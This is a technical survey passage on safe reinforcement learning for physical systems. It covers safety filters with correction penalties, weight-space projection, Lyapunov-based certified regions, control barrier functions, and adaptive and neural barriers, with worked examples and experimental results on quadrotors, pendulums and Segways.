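Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested correction penalties on a real machine. Their predictive filter looked for a safe plan whose first action was as close as possible to the proposed one. They treated the filter as part of the environment, penalized the squared correction, and started each training episode from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. The learner used PPO and stored its proposed action with the result of the action the filter executed.

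The researchers trained the controllers in simulation and then tested them on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadrotor, which had to trace a figure eight twice in 15 seconds. The filter was active in every flight. They tested each controller in five flights, and the highest possible score was 375.

| Training method | Average score in flight | Training steps that violated a constraint |
|---|---|---|
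| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 14.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 11.9% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% |

The best controller trained with the filter scored 20% higher than the one trained with neither filter nor penalty. This supports training a learner with the filter it will later use in flight. But training with an ordinary penalty for constraint violations achieved almost all of the same improvement, leaving a difference of only about 1.4% between the two.

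All the learning took place in simulation, so the flights do not show that the method can learn safely on hardware. Even in simulation, the constraints did not always hold. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened them so that the filter could always find a solution, and had set the error bound to 0.0515, although the largest error they measured was 0.1267. They chose the lower value because the data contained many outliers, but a guarantee based on it does not cover the larger errors in their own data.

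Separate simulations with a more accurate model show how much a learner can come to depend on its filter. With a correction weight of 1, the controller scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on but only 31 with it off. With a weight of 10, it scored about 211 either way. All the controllers violated constraints without the filter, including those with the largest penalties, so a high score without the filter is not evidence that it is safe to remove.

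In the same simulations, training with the filter was about five times slower per step, but the learner passed a score of 200 with 2.5 times fewer steps than the plain method. That trade-off makes sense when each step takes time on a real machine, but less so in a fast simulator. The same paper also tested the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which did not converge on these tasks. It suggests that the number of variables and the difficulty of ensuring safety were to blame.

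### Projecting the policy's parameters

A filter is necessary after training because the learner's own policy may still propose unsafe actions. Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, try to make the policy itself safe by projecting each change to its parameters. If ordinary training would change the parameters θ by Δ_raw, their method applies

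Δ = argmin_d ‖d − Δ_raw‖², subject to g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·d + (L/2)·‖d‖² ≤ 0

Here g is a safety score for the whole policy, negative or zero when the policy is safe, and L is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of g changes. Suppose a policy has one parameter, a score of −0.5, a slope of 2 and an L of 4. If the training update is a step of 1, the method shortens it to about 0.21, the largest step for which the formula guarantees a score of zero or below.

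Cao and Borrelli can't compute this slope directly for a large network, so they keep a list of recent parameter changes and their safety scores, and look for the best safe combination of those changes. The size of the problem then depends on the length of the list rather than the number of parameters. Training starts from a known safe controller plus a neural network whose output is initially zero. If the starting policy is safe and L is large enough, every later policy is safe too, because each step preserves the condition for the next.

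A filter has to check one action in one state, but this safety score has to cover every state the policy might reach. In their control experiment, Cao and Borrelli checked a 50 × 50 grid of states for an object with a position and a velocity. With six state variables, the same grid spacing would require nearly 16 billion points. The algorithm also scores the raw policy change before shrinking it, so engineers who had no model and measured the score on the real machine would have to run a policy that might be unsafe.

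In the experiment, the network had to imitate a deliberately bad teacher, a noisy and overly aggressive controller. The trained policy behaved more like the teacher but still brought the object to rest from starting states where the original safe controller succeeded and the teacher failed. Cao and Borrelli list conservatism as the main limitation, because the method can reject or shrink harmful changes but does not search for better ones.

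In a follow-up, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) explain why projecting parameters exactly is so hard. Even if the safe actions in each state form a convex set, the parameters that produce them generally do not. The states also share parameters, so correcting the action in one state changes the actions in others. Their new method alternates one step of imitation with several steps that pull the network's actions towards their projections. On a simulated racing task, the trained network violated constraints in 1% of episodes when run without a filter, compared with 15% for plain imitation. Even at 1%, a car that has to stay on the track would still need a filter.

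### A projection onto a fixed set

None of these projections revises the safe set. The filter takes the list of permitted actions as given, so in the car example it would keep using v²/9 no matter how many braking runs the learner completed. A bound that is too wide therefore still reduces the learner's performance. Oh and colleagues rule out this loss by assuming a perfect filter. Correction penalties can increase the loss, because they also train the learner to avoid safe actions that the filter wrongly forbids. The learner may then collect less data near the edge of the safe set, where an engineer would need data to justify enlarging it.

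Projection moves an unsafe proposed action only as far as the computed boundary, so it offers little protection if the error bound is too narrow. A learner that keeps proposing too much speed therefore stays at the boundary, and its safety depends on the error bound at every step.

An engineer can combine projection with learning for safety by recomputing the permitted actions as data arrive, but the same proposal may then produce a different action. If the limit rises from 1 to 2, a proposal of 3 produces an acceleration of 2 instead of 1, and a critic that treated the filter as part of the environment now has the wrong value for that proposal. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the task policy together, so the policy must adapt to a changing filter. The policy learns from fresh data, while the filter also learns from stored transitions. This is learning for safety, but it isn't safe learning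 because the stored transitions include earlier unsafe ones.

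## How can a Lyapunov function guide learning?

A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like function whose decrease along every trajectory proves that the system stays in a region and settles. It can show that a policy is itself safe within that region, whereas a safety filter corrects a policy that may be unsafe. The learner's current policy can then also bring the system back after an experiment. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) gives the example of a ball rolling on a flat surface. Friction keeps reducing the ball's kinetic energy, so it must eventually stop, even if we can't predict exactly where or when.

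### A number that only goes down

Put the goal state at zero. A function v is a Lyapunov function for a given policy if

v(0) = 0, v(x) > 0 for every other x, and v(next state) < v(x) for every x other than 0

The last condition often holds in only part of the state space, so engineers look for a *level set*, all the states with v(x) ≤ c, on which it holds everywhere. Such a set is invariant, meaning that a system that starts in it stays in it, because each step lowers v and so keeps it below c. If the dynamics are continuous, v also falls to zero and the system converges to the goal. Engineers call a set with both properties a *region of attraction*.

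Suppose a policy halves the state at every step, apart from a model error of at most s times the state's size:

next x = x/2 + e, with |e| ≤ s·|x|

If the Lyapunov function is v(x) = x², its next value in the worst case is (0.5 + s)²·x², so v is certain to decrease when s is below 0.5. With s = 0.3, v falls by at least 36% per step, but with s = 0.6, an error could push the state from 1 to 1.1, away from the goal.

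The bound s can differ from state to state, because the learner has data from only some of them. The certified region is the largest level set on which the data have brought s below 0.5. If s is below 0.5 between −2 and 3, the certified region runs only from −2 to 2, because the level sets of x² are symmetric. A start at 2.5 would also be safe, since errors this small can't carry the state past zero. A lopsided function, x² on the left and 4x²/9 on the right, would certify everything from −2 to 3. The size of the certified region therefore depends on the choice of function as well as the data.

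### Letting the learner choose only downhill moves

In Perkins and Barto's method, a designer writes several controllers that all decrease the same Lyapunov function, v, and the learner only decides which controller runs next. If each controller lowers v by at least 0.1 per turn, a system that starts at v = 2 reaches its target within 20 turns, whatever the learner chooses. As with the reachability supervisor, the proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. In a noisy system where each turn has only some chance of lowering v, they can still prove that the system eventually reaches the target, provided v has an upper limit, but they can't guarantee a maximum number of turns.

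They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging and balance. Its motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the pendulum has energy 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright, so they used v = 2 − energy. Two controllers pushed in the direction of motion, one harder than the other, and both always added energy. At energy 2 the motor switched off and the pendulum coasted to the top, so the energy could never exceed 2, which also ruled out dangerously fast motion.

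Perkins and Barto then removed this built-in knowledge in stages, with 25 training runs at each stage. They stopped any trial that lasted 900 seconds.

| Controllers the learner could use | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Average time, first 10 tests | Average time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
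| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller, without the switch-off at energy 2 | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The restricted learner was competent from the start and never took longer than 35.2 seconds in a trial. It also ended up faster than the stronger energy controller used alone, which took 24.8 seconds. But the other learners eventually overtook it. A fast swing-up sometimes requires pushing against the pendulum's motion to turn it around sooner, which briefly reduces its energy, and the restriction forbids that. The pattern was the same for a simulated three-joint robot arm. With the restriction, the learner's average cost at the end of training was 320, compared with 284 without it, but its highest cost in a single test was 2,412 instead of 244,510.

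The method requires a known Lyapunov function and, in these examples, known dynamics. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a learner with known dynamics could train in simulation, where safety doesn't matter. Their method is safe learning but not learning for safety, because it doesn't use data to update the safety analysis.

### A certified region that grows with the data

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. Its method starts with a rough model, a Lyapunov function v, and a policy that stabilizes the system in a small region around the goal. A Gaussian process learns the model error. The algorithm then cycles through bounding, testing, enlarging and measuring.

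For a state x and action u, the Gaussian process predicts the next state μ with an uncertainty σ. This gives an interval for v one step later:

v(μ) ± L_v · β · σ

L_v limits how fast v can change between states, and β sets how many standard deviations the interval covers. If the upper end of the interval is below v(x), the action decreases v even in the worst case the interval allows.

A computer can't test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid and requires some margin:

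upper end < v(x) − L_Δ · τ, with L_Δ = L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the policy can change. Together they limit how much the one-step change in v can differ between a grid point and nearby states. If every grid point in a level set passes, v decreases throughout the level set, including between the points.

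In the scalar example, v = x² has a slope of at most 4 between −2 and 2. With L_f = 1, L_π = 0 and a grid with τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.08, so from a state of 1, the upper end for v at the next state must be below 0.92. Suppose the model predicts that the state will go from 1 to 0.5, give or take 0.2. The formula gives an upper end of 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.05, so the test fails, even though the next state can't be above 0.7, where v is 0.49. The formula is too pessimistic because it uses the steepest slope of v anywhere in the region. Near the predicted state the slope is at most 1.4, which gives an upper end of 0.53, so the test passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local slopes like this in their experiment, which makes the region grow faster without weakening the guarantee.

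The margin can also make the test fail close to the goal, where v is tiny. Even with a perfect model, the scalar example fails within about 0.33 of zero. The theory therefore treats the starting policy's small region as already certified.

Ideally, the algorithm would enlarge the region by finding the policy that allows the largest c. This is intractable, so the practical version adjusts the policy by gradient descent to reduce its long-run cost, with a penalty on the worst-case change in v. It then fixes the policy and looks for the largest c at which every grid point in the level set passes. If the new policy has a smaller certified region, the learner can go back to the old one.

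The learner can then experiment. It may try action u in state x if x is in the certified region and the upper end of the interval is at most c. The action may raise v, provided the next state stays inside the region. With a certified region from −2 to 2, a learner at 1 could try an action that might take the system to 1.9, raising v from 1 to 3.6. Afterwards the current policy brings the system back. The algorithm picks the permitted experiment with the widest interval, where the model is least certain, and uses the measurement to update the Gaussian process. As the intervals narrow, more grid points pass, so c can rise and more experiments become available.

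The loop therefore joins safe learning with learning for safety, like the method of Fisac and colleagues. But their method keeps the learner's policy separate from the safe action, whereas here a single policy performs the task, defines the certified region and brings the system back. Every improvement to the policy changes the safety analysis, so the computer has to test a new policy before the system uses it. The test doesn't have to be fast, because the old policy stays safe in its own region in the meantime.

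In the theoretical version, each new interval is intersected with all the earlier ones, so intervals can only narrow and an experiment once classified as safe stays safe. The quadrotor's safe set shrank when new data contradicted the old bound. Intersection rules out such a correction, so it depends on every interval being right. If they all are, no experiment takes the system out of its true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that, after finitely many measurements, the algorithm explores at least as much as an ideal competitor that knows the one-step outcomes inside its safe set to a chosen accuracy. This exploration guarantee assumes that the learner can reach any state in the region to run its experiment. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

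They tried the practical version on a simulated pendulum that started near upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back upright once it leaned past a certain angle. The initial model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell, and the learned policy controlled it far better than the initial one.

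This success was on one simulated system with two state variables. The team fixed β at 2 because the value required by the theory made the intervals very wide. With β = 2, the decrease is highly probable at each state separately, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee for the whole region at once. The grid test also has the same scaling problem as grid-based reachability.

### A budget for violations

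Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function for a different purpose. They let violations happen and limit the expected total over a run to a budget d₀. Each state has a cost d(x), such as 1 for being on an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Their function W satisfies

d(x) + expected W(next state) ≤ W(x), and W(start) ≤ d₀

On average, W falls at each step by at least the size of any violation, and it can't go below zero, so the expected total violation can't exceed W's starting value.

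To construct W, they start from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. Its own expected future cost satisfies both conditions but leaves no room for a riskier policy. They therefore add an allowance ε to the cost of every step and recompute the expected total. If the allowance is the same in every state, the largest one that fits the budget is

ε = (d₀ − baseline's expected cost) / baseline's expected number of steps

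If the budget is 5 violations and the baseline is expected to commit 2 in 60 steps, the allowance is (5 − 2)/60 = 0.05 per step. In each state, the new policy may then choose actions whose expected number of violations, measured with W, exceeds the baseline's by at most 0.05. This restriction is linear in the action probabilities, so a linear program can find the best permitted choice. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next round. With an exact model, every policy in the sequence stays within the budget and none performs worse than the one before. A more general linear program lets the allowance vary between states.

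Chow and colleagues tested this on a 25 × 25 grid where a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination in as few moves as possible. The vehicle could drive over obstacles, but each time counted as 1 toward a limit, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. With a known model and a limit of 5, the method stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. More conservative methods hardly improved on the baseline. A method that penalizes violations came close to the best possible reward in most settings, but exceeded the limit when obstacles were dense.

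They also ran versions that learned without a model, using neural networks and a random starting policy. Because of the random start, early policies could exceed the budget, but once a version had found a policy that met the budget, later policies stayed within it. The exact guarantee no longer holds, because the networks' estimates contain errors.

Even when the guarantee holds, this is not safe learning as defined here. A limit of 0.05 expected crashes per trip allows a car to crash on one trip in 20, and no state is forbidden. Limiting an expected total makes more sense for quantities that accumulate, such as wear or energy use, than for a collision that must never happen.

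### Settling down is not the same as staying clear

Berkenkamp and colleagues limit the state at every moment, but they define failure as leaving the region of attraction. That definition suits a pendulum, which either stays up or falls, better than it suits a robot moving among obstacles.

Suppose a robot drives towards a goal and v is the squared distance between them. If v decreases everywhere within 3 m of the goal, the theorem certifies the whole disc. But if there's a pillar 1 m from the goal, a robot that starts directly behind the pillar can drive into it while v decreases all the way. Stability therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles. An engineer can lower c until the level set excludes the pillar, but this reduces the radius to less than 1 m and removes at least eight ninths of the certified area. A function with stretched level sets might recover some of that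 area, if it also decreases as the robot moves.

Stability isn't necessary for safety either. A drone that patrols a room can stay clear of the walls forever without settling anywhere. A Lyapunov function v for a single goal state can't certify this behaviour, because v would have to keep falling. Barrier functions don't require the system to settle and only limit how it may approach the edge of a set.

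### Finding the function

A badly chosen function fails the decrease test, so it may certify very little, but it doesn't make the system unsafe. Energy is a natural candidate for mechanical systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's expected total future cost, a by-product of training. If every step before reaching the goal has a positive cost, and future costs aren't discounted, the expected remaining total falls by each step's cost.

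There is no universal method, as Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperlyve*. One of their examples is the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂

which always settles at zero, although no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to be the function. In a 2018 talk, Berkenkamp called finding the right function difficult and presented a network of this kind as a follow-up to the pendulum work.

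A network can satisfy the conditions at every training point and still fail between them. Researchers therefore pair the training program with a verifier, which searches the whole region for violations and returns any it finds as new training examples. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a common type of network is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program splits the state space into regions where the network is linear and checks them in parallel. For the system above, a first attempt with eight units produced 16 regions, ten of which contained violations. The program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and proved stability for systems that the best existing verifiers couldn't handle.

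*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function v together. It builds some of its networks so that v is automatically positive away from the goal, which leaves only the decrease to verify. On a pendulum, the best network certified an average area of 821 in the state space, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic function. But on a car following a circular path, the quadratic function certified the larger area, 56 compared with 24.

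Their pendulum was also easy to control. Its motor could produce about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so it could recover from any angle, unlike the pendulum of Berkenkamp and colleagues. A complete run with the best network took about four minutes for the pendulum and under three for the car, each with two state variables. The proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal, where the decrease is too slight to verify numerically, so they show that the system gets close to the goal but not that it settles there exactly.

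Verification can be much faster. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports checking a Lyapunov function for a pendulum in about a second, with success in all four training runs per setting. A general-purpose solver ran for more than an hour without an answer in two of four trials. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combines a quadratic function, which provides structure, with a neural network, which adds flexibility.

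Other groups look for a readable formula. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) use a language model to propose the form of the function and convex optimization to fit the coefficients. On every benchmark, this beat the neural, algebraic and generative methods they compared it with. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) uses recorded trajectories to search for the best formula overall, whereas earlier symbolic methods searched only locally.

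Much of this work starts from known equations, so it shows how to find a Lyapunov function but not how to learn safely on an unknown machine. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) comes closer by learning a controller from data for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet. A formal solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region it checked.

Perkins and Barto suggested another approach in 2002. If one function decreases for a whole class of systems, a learner could use it safely on any of them without knowing which it will face. The 2026 work on Lipschitz networks learns similar robust functions. Such a function would suit the loop of Berkenkamp and colleagues, because it remains valid when data rule out part of the class. The computer would then need a new proof only to enlarge the certified region, and could rely on the old proof until the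 new one was ready.

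## How do barrier functions work with learned models?

A barrier function drops the requirement that the system settle. It is a function h that is nonnegative on a set of states inside the constraint set, and the controller limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

The designer chooses the rate constant α. The condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the set, where h is large, but not to fall at all at the edge, where h is zero. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so the system never leaves the set.

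### A limit on the action

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, the controller sets its speed u, and h is the distance to the wall. The true speed can exceed the command by up to 0.5 m/s. With α = 1 per second, the worst-case condition is u + 0.5 ≤ h, so at 2 m the controller may command up to 1.5 m/s. If data reduce the error bound to 0.1 m/s, it may command up to 1.9 m/s. The smaller bound also lets the robot get closer, because the maximum forward command reaches zero at 0.1 m from the wall instead of 0.5 m.

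The same calculation works for any system in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u + d(x)

Here f is the motion without any action, g the effect of the action and d the model error. The barrier condition becomes

∇h·g(x)·u ≥ −α·h(x) − ∇h·f(x) + E(x)

where E(x) is the most by which the error could lower dh/dt. Once the state is known, everything except u is a fixed number, so the constraint is linear in the action. The filter then projects the proposed action onto the permitted ones. With a linear constraint, this projection is a *quadratic program*, and a computer can solve one this small at every control step. If the learner proposes 3 m/s at a distance of 2 m, the robot executes 1.5. Learning improves the filter by adding an estimate of d to f and by shrinking E.

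If the effect of the action is itself uncertain, the constraint is no longer linear, because a larger action brings a larger error. In *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) use a Gaussian process to learn f and g together, and require the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability. The resulting problem is still convex and quick to solve. They also calculate how long an action stays safe before the filter has to run again, which addresses the late overrides that can cause a reachability supervisor to fail.

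The function h has to be chosen so that some action satisfies the condition in every state of the set. Distance works for a robot whose speed the controller sets directly, but it doesn't work for a car, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. One solution is to use the safety value function from reachability analysis, V = distance − v²/9. The gradual filter that started braking 21.1 m from the wall was a barrier condition on V with α = 1. Another is a *high-order barrier*, which applies the condition twice, first to h and then to the quantity dh/dt + α·h. With both rate constants equal to 1, the car's acceleration must satisfy

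acceleration ≤ distance − 2v

This needs no grid computation, which is much of the appeal of barrier functions, but the formula does not account for how strong the brakes are.

### A filter around reinforcement learning

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combine a barrier filter with a learner and a Gaussian process for the model error. They use the discrete-time condition

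h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state)

so with η = 0.1, h may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. The filter requires this for every error within about two standard deviations of the Gaussian process's estimate. After each round of training, the program updates both the policy and the Gaussian process, so the method combines safe learning with learning for safety.

Their main addition concerns the learning signal that projection removes. An ordinary update searches for improvements around the proposed action, even if the filter executed a different one. Cheng and colleagues instead add the earlier corrections to the policy's output:

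executed action = policy's action + remembered corrections + new correction

If the learner proposed an acceleration of 3 and the filter executed 1, the stored correction is −2. The next round starts from 1, and random variation around that value produces safe actions about half the time.

Recomputing every past correction would mean storing every past policy, so a second neural network learns to predict the sum of those corrections. Errors in this network don't affect safety, because the filter checks the total action before the system executes it, but they remove a separate guarantee that limits how much performance can drop from one policy to the next.

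The first test was a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's initial model overestimated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. Cheng and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, each with and without the filter. Both violated the limit severely while learning without the filter, but with it they never left the permitted range and quickly came close to the best possible performance. Under the first filtered policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range, but by the end of training it no longer had to intervene. The motor had about three times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it could correct most mistakes.

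The second test was a line of five simulated cars in congested traffic. The learner controlled the fourth car and tried to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from its neighbours. Its model left out drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. Runs with the filter had no violations, while almost every run without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never found a good policy on this task, but with the filter it still kept the required distance. That is better evidence for the filter than the successful runs, because safety didn't depend on the learner becoming competent.

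The unfiltered learners had neither a model nor a barrier, so these tests don't compare barrier functions with other filters. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a valid h is available and acknowledge that finding one is difficult.

### Learning only the error in the barrier

A Gaussian process for the full dynamics learns many things that have no bearing on safety. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, learn only the error in dh/dt:

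true dh/dt = model's dh/dt + b(x) + a(x)·u

In each state, b is a single number and a has one number for each component of the action, regardless of how many state variables the system has. The training data come from running the system, recording h, differentiating it numerically and comparing the result with the model's prediction. Neural networks learn a and b from these data, and the filter uses the corrected rate of change of h in its quadratic program.

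A new controller takes the system into new states, where the networks may be wrong. Taylor and colleagues therefore alternate between running the system and retraining on all the data collected. They also blend the new controller with the original one, giving the new controller a larger share with each run.

They tested this on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. In simulation, they changed its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% while the filter's model kept the original values. The barrier function h limited a combination of tilt and tilt rate. With the wrong model, the filter let h drop below zero twice. After ten training runs from different starting states, h stayed positive. On a real Segway, the barrier limited only the tilt rate. When the filter relied on the model alone, the vehicle broke this limit while following a speed profile. After three data-collection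 runs, the corrected filter kept the Segway within the limit on the same profile.

This is learning for safety but not safe learning, because nothing guaranteed safety during the training runs. On the real Segway, the model-based filter in use was already known to allow violations. These were acceptable because exceeding a tilt-rate limit does not mean falling over. The result is also weak evidence about other speed profiles, since the real Segway repeated the one it had trained on.

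The corrected filter has no error bound either. It treats the networks' output as exact, and Taylor and colleagues note that safety degrades if the estimate is wrong. If the estimated dh/dt is too high by at most δ, h can fall as low as −δ/α. With α = 1, an undetected speed error of 0.1 m/s would let the robot go up to 0.1 m past the line it was supposed to stay behind. A follow-up, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020), calculates a worst-case bound of this kind for a Segway. In the experiment, h stayed above the bound both with and without learning, and learning improved the bound. But the δ in the calculation came from the final run, so the bound described that run and did not predict the next one.

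### Estimating parameters during operation

Adaptive barrier methods update the model while the system runs. Most assume that the form of the equations is known and only some constants are unknown, such as a drag coefficient or a payload's mass.

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, points out a danger in running the estimator separately from the filter. An estimator that minimizes its average error may be temporarily wrong just when the system is near the edge. Kamaldar therefore includes the barrier in the rule that updates the estimate. One part of the update reduces the prediction error, as usual. Another pushes the estimate in the pessimistic direction, with a weight of

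1 / (h·(1 + h))

This is 0.5 when h is 1 and about 9 when h is 0.1. So if an unknown steady wind is pushing a robot towards a wall, the estimate of the wind increases as the robot gets close.

Kamaldar proves that the system stays in the set for any constant parameters within known limits, and that the filter permits every action a fixed worst-case filter would. Tests on a simulated car, a wheeled robot and a drone passing through a narrow gate in a crosswind support this. The proof does not cover parameters that change over time, such as a gusting wind.

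*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) applies the filter to a *reference model*, an idealized machine whose equations are known exactly. The filter finds a safe command for the reference model, and an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow the model. A safety margin covers the gap between the two. Part of the margin shrinks as the real machine follows more closely. The rest depends on fixed bounds on the parameter errors and on the size of the state and the command, so it remains even when tracking is perfect.

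In a simulation with a quadrotor and a spherical obstacle, filters that ignored the model error led to collisions. Two earlier adaptive barriers prevented collisions but made the quadrotor oscillate, because the filter and the adaptive controller worked against each other. The new method gave a smoother path.

### Neural Barriers

A neural network can replace the assumed equations if the filter accounts for a bound on the network's error. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) run three programs in parallel. The filter computes a safe action 100 times a second, another program updates the error bound 10 times a second, and the third retrains the network on recent data about twice a second. The filter uses the latest available network, so it never has to wait for training to finish.

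The error bound comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. If 90 of the last 100 predictions were within 0.4 m/s² of the measured acceleration, the 90% bound is about 0.4 m/s². Pan and colleagues give recent errors more weight and calculate the bound only from data the current network has not trained on. When the wind changes, the predictions get worse and the bound widens within a fraction of a second, before the network has learned anything about the new wind.

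The first tests used a simulated robot that had to follow a circle lying inside a forbidden sphere, so the filter constantly had to keep it outside. An unknown force pulled the robot towards the centre, pushed it away, or alternated between the two. Pan and colleagues aimed for bounds that contain the true error only 60% of the time, because higher confidence made the robot too cautious at first. With these bounds, the robot never entered the sphere in any trial. When the force alternated, the robot stayed 0.36 m from the sphere on average while learning online, compared with 1.59 m under a worst-case filter that learned no model. An older adaptive barrier let it spend 42.5% of the time inside the sphere, but that method assumes constant parameters, so an alternating force was a hard test for it.

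A 60% bound is a weak basis for a safety guarantee. There were no violations partly because the filter guards against the most harmful error within the bound, and most errors outside it will do less harm. The bound is also approximate because it treats noisy acceleration measurements as exact. Pan and colleagues derive a stricter bound that avoids this by assuming limits on how fast the error and the trajectory can change. With that bound and the alternating force, the robot stayed 2.62 m away, farther than with the filter that did no learning.

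They then flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure eight past two obstacles, in a 7.6 m/s wind from three fans. It had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. These flights used the approximate bound at 90% confidence. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Filter | Time spent closer than 1 m | Average distance from the 1 m boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
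| Older adaptive barrier, constant unknown force | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural, training starts after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural, training starts after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural, trained beforehand on 150 seconds of flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Same, with another 150 seconds of training data | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The figures Pan and colleagues report don't support their claims that their approach guarantees safety at all times and that the version trained beforehand preserved safety throughout the experiment. In a 150-second flight, 0.38% is about half a second and 1.43% about two seconds. The intrusions were mostly shallow, with an average maximum depth of about half a centimetre for the version that waited 20 seconds and about 12 cm for the one that waited four. The neural filter was far safer than the older adaptive barrier. It let the quadrotor fly about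 10 cm closer to the boundary on average than the worst-case filter did, but it also led to more frequent violations. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the boundary protects.

### When no action is permitted

If every available action violates the constraint, the quadratic program has no solution, so the filter is *infeasible* and has no action to execute. Kamaldar notes that this can happen even when a safe action exists.

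Weak actuators are one reason that no command may satisfy the barrier condition. Suppose the robot can reverse at no more than 0.2 m/s and the error bound is 0.5. At 0.2 m from the wall, the robot would have to reverse at 0.3 m/s or faster to satisfy the condition, which it can't do. The high-order barrier for the car has the same problem. When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the barrier requires a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the brakes deliver at most 6. Yet the car is in the safe set, since it can stop in 11.1 m even with the weakest brakes the error bound allows.

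A wide error bound can cause infeasibility even with unlimited power. If the data don't show whether a command moves the robot forwards or backwards, a stronger command only makes the worst case worse. Narrowing the bound solves this and also helps the robot with the weak motor. With a bound of 0.1, that robot could still approach at 0.1 m/s from 0.2 m away. But the filter needs an action to execute before it can get new data.

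Cheng and colleagues let the optimization program violate the barrier constraint by an amount ε, with a large penalty so that it does so only when necessary. If ε never exceeds a maximum ε_max, the system stays in the larger set where h ≥ −ε_max/η. With ε_max = 0.01 and η = 0.1, h can fall to −0.1. This is harmless if the designer left a margin between h = 0 and the actual hazard, but not if h = 0 is the surface of a wall.

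Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, suggest accepting more risk. Their method learns the size of random disturbances from data and keeps a margin that shrinks as measurements accumulate. For one state variable after t measurements, the margin is

√( t / ((t − 2)·δ) ) standard deviations

where δ is the accepted probability of a violation at the next step. After ten measurements, the margin is 5 standard deviations for δ = 5% and 2.5 for δ = 20%. If no action is permitted at 5%, a search can find the smallest δ at which one is. The operator then at least knows how much risk the system is taking, but the action is no safer than before.

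A *backup barrier function* deals more thoroughly with the problem of weak actuators. The filter predicts where a known safe controller would take the system, and permits only actions from which that controller could still keep it safe. The backup controller's own action then remains available as a safe choice. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026) extends this to systems with unknown parameters. An estimator supplies a certified error bound for each parameter, and the filter tightens its constraints according to how strongly an error would change the predicted path. The paper proves that the system stays safe within its actuator limits, but the method still requires someone to supply the backup controller.

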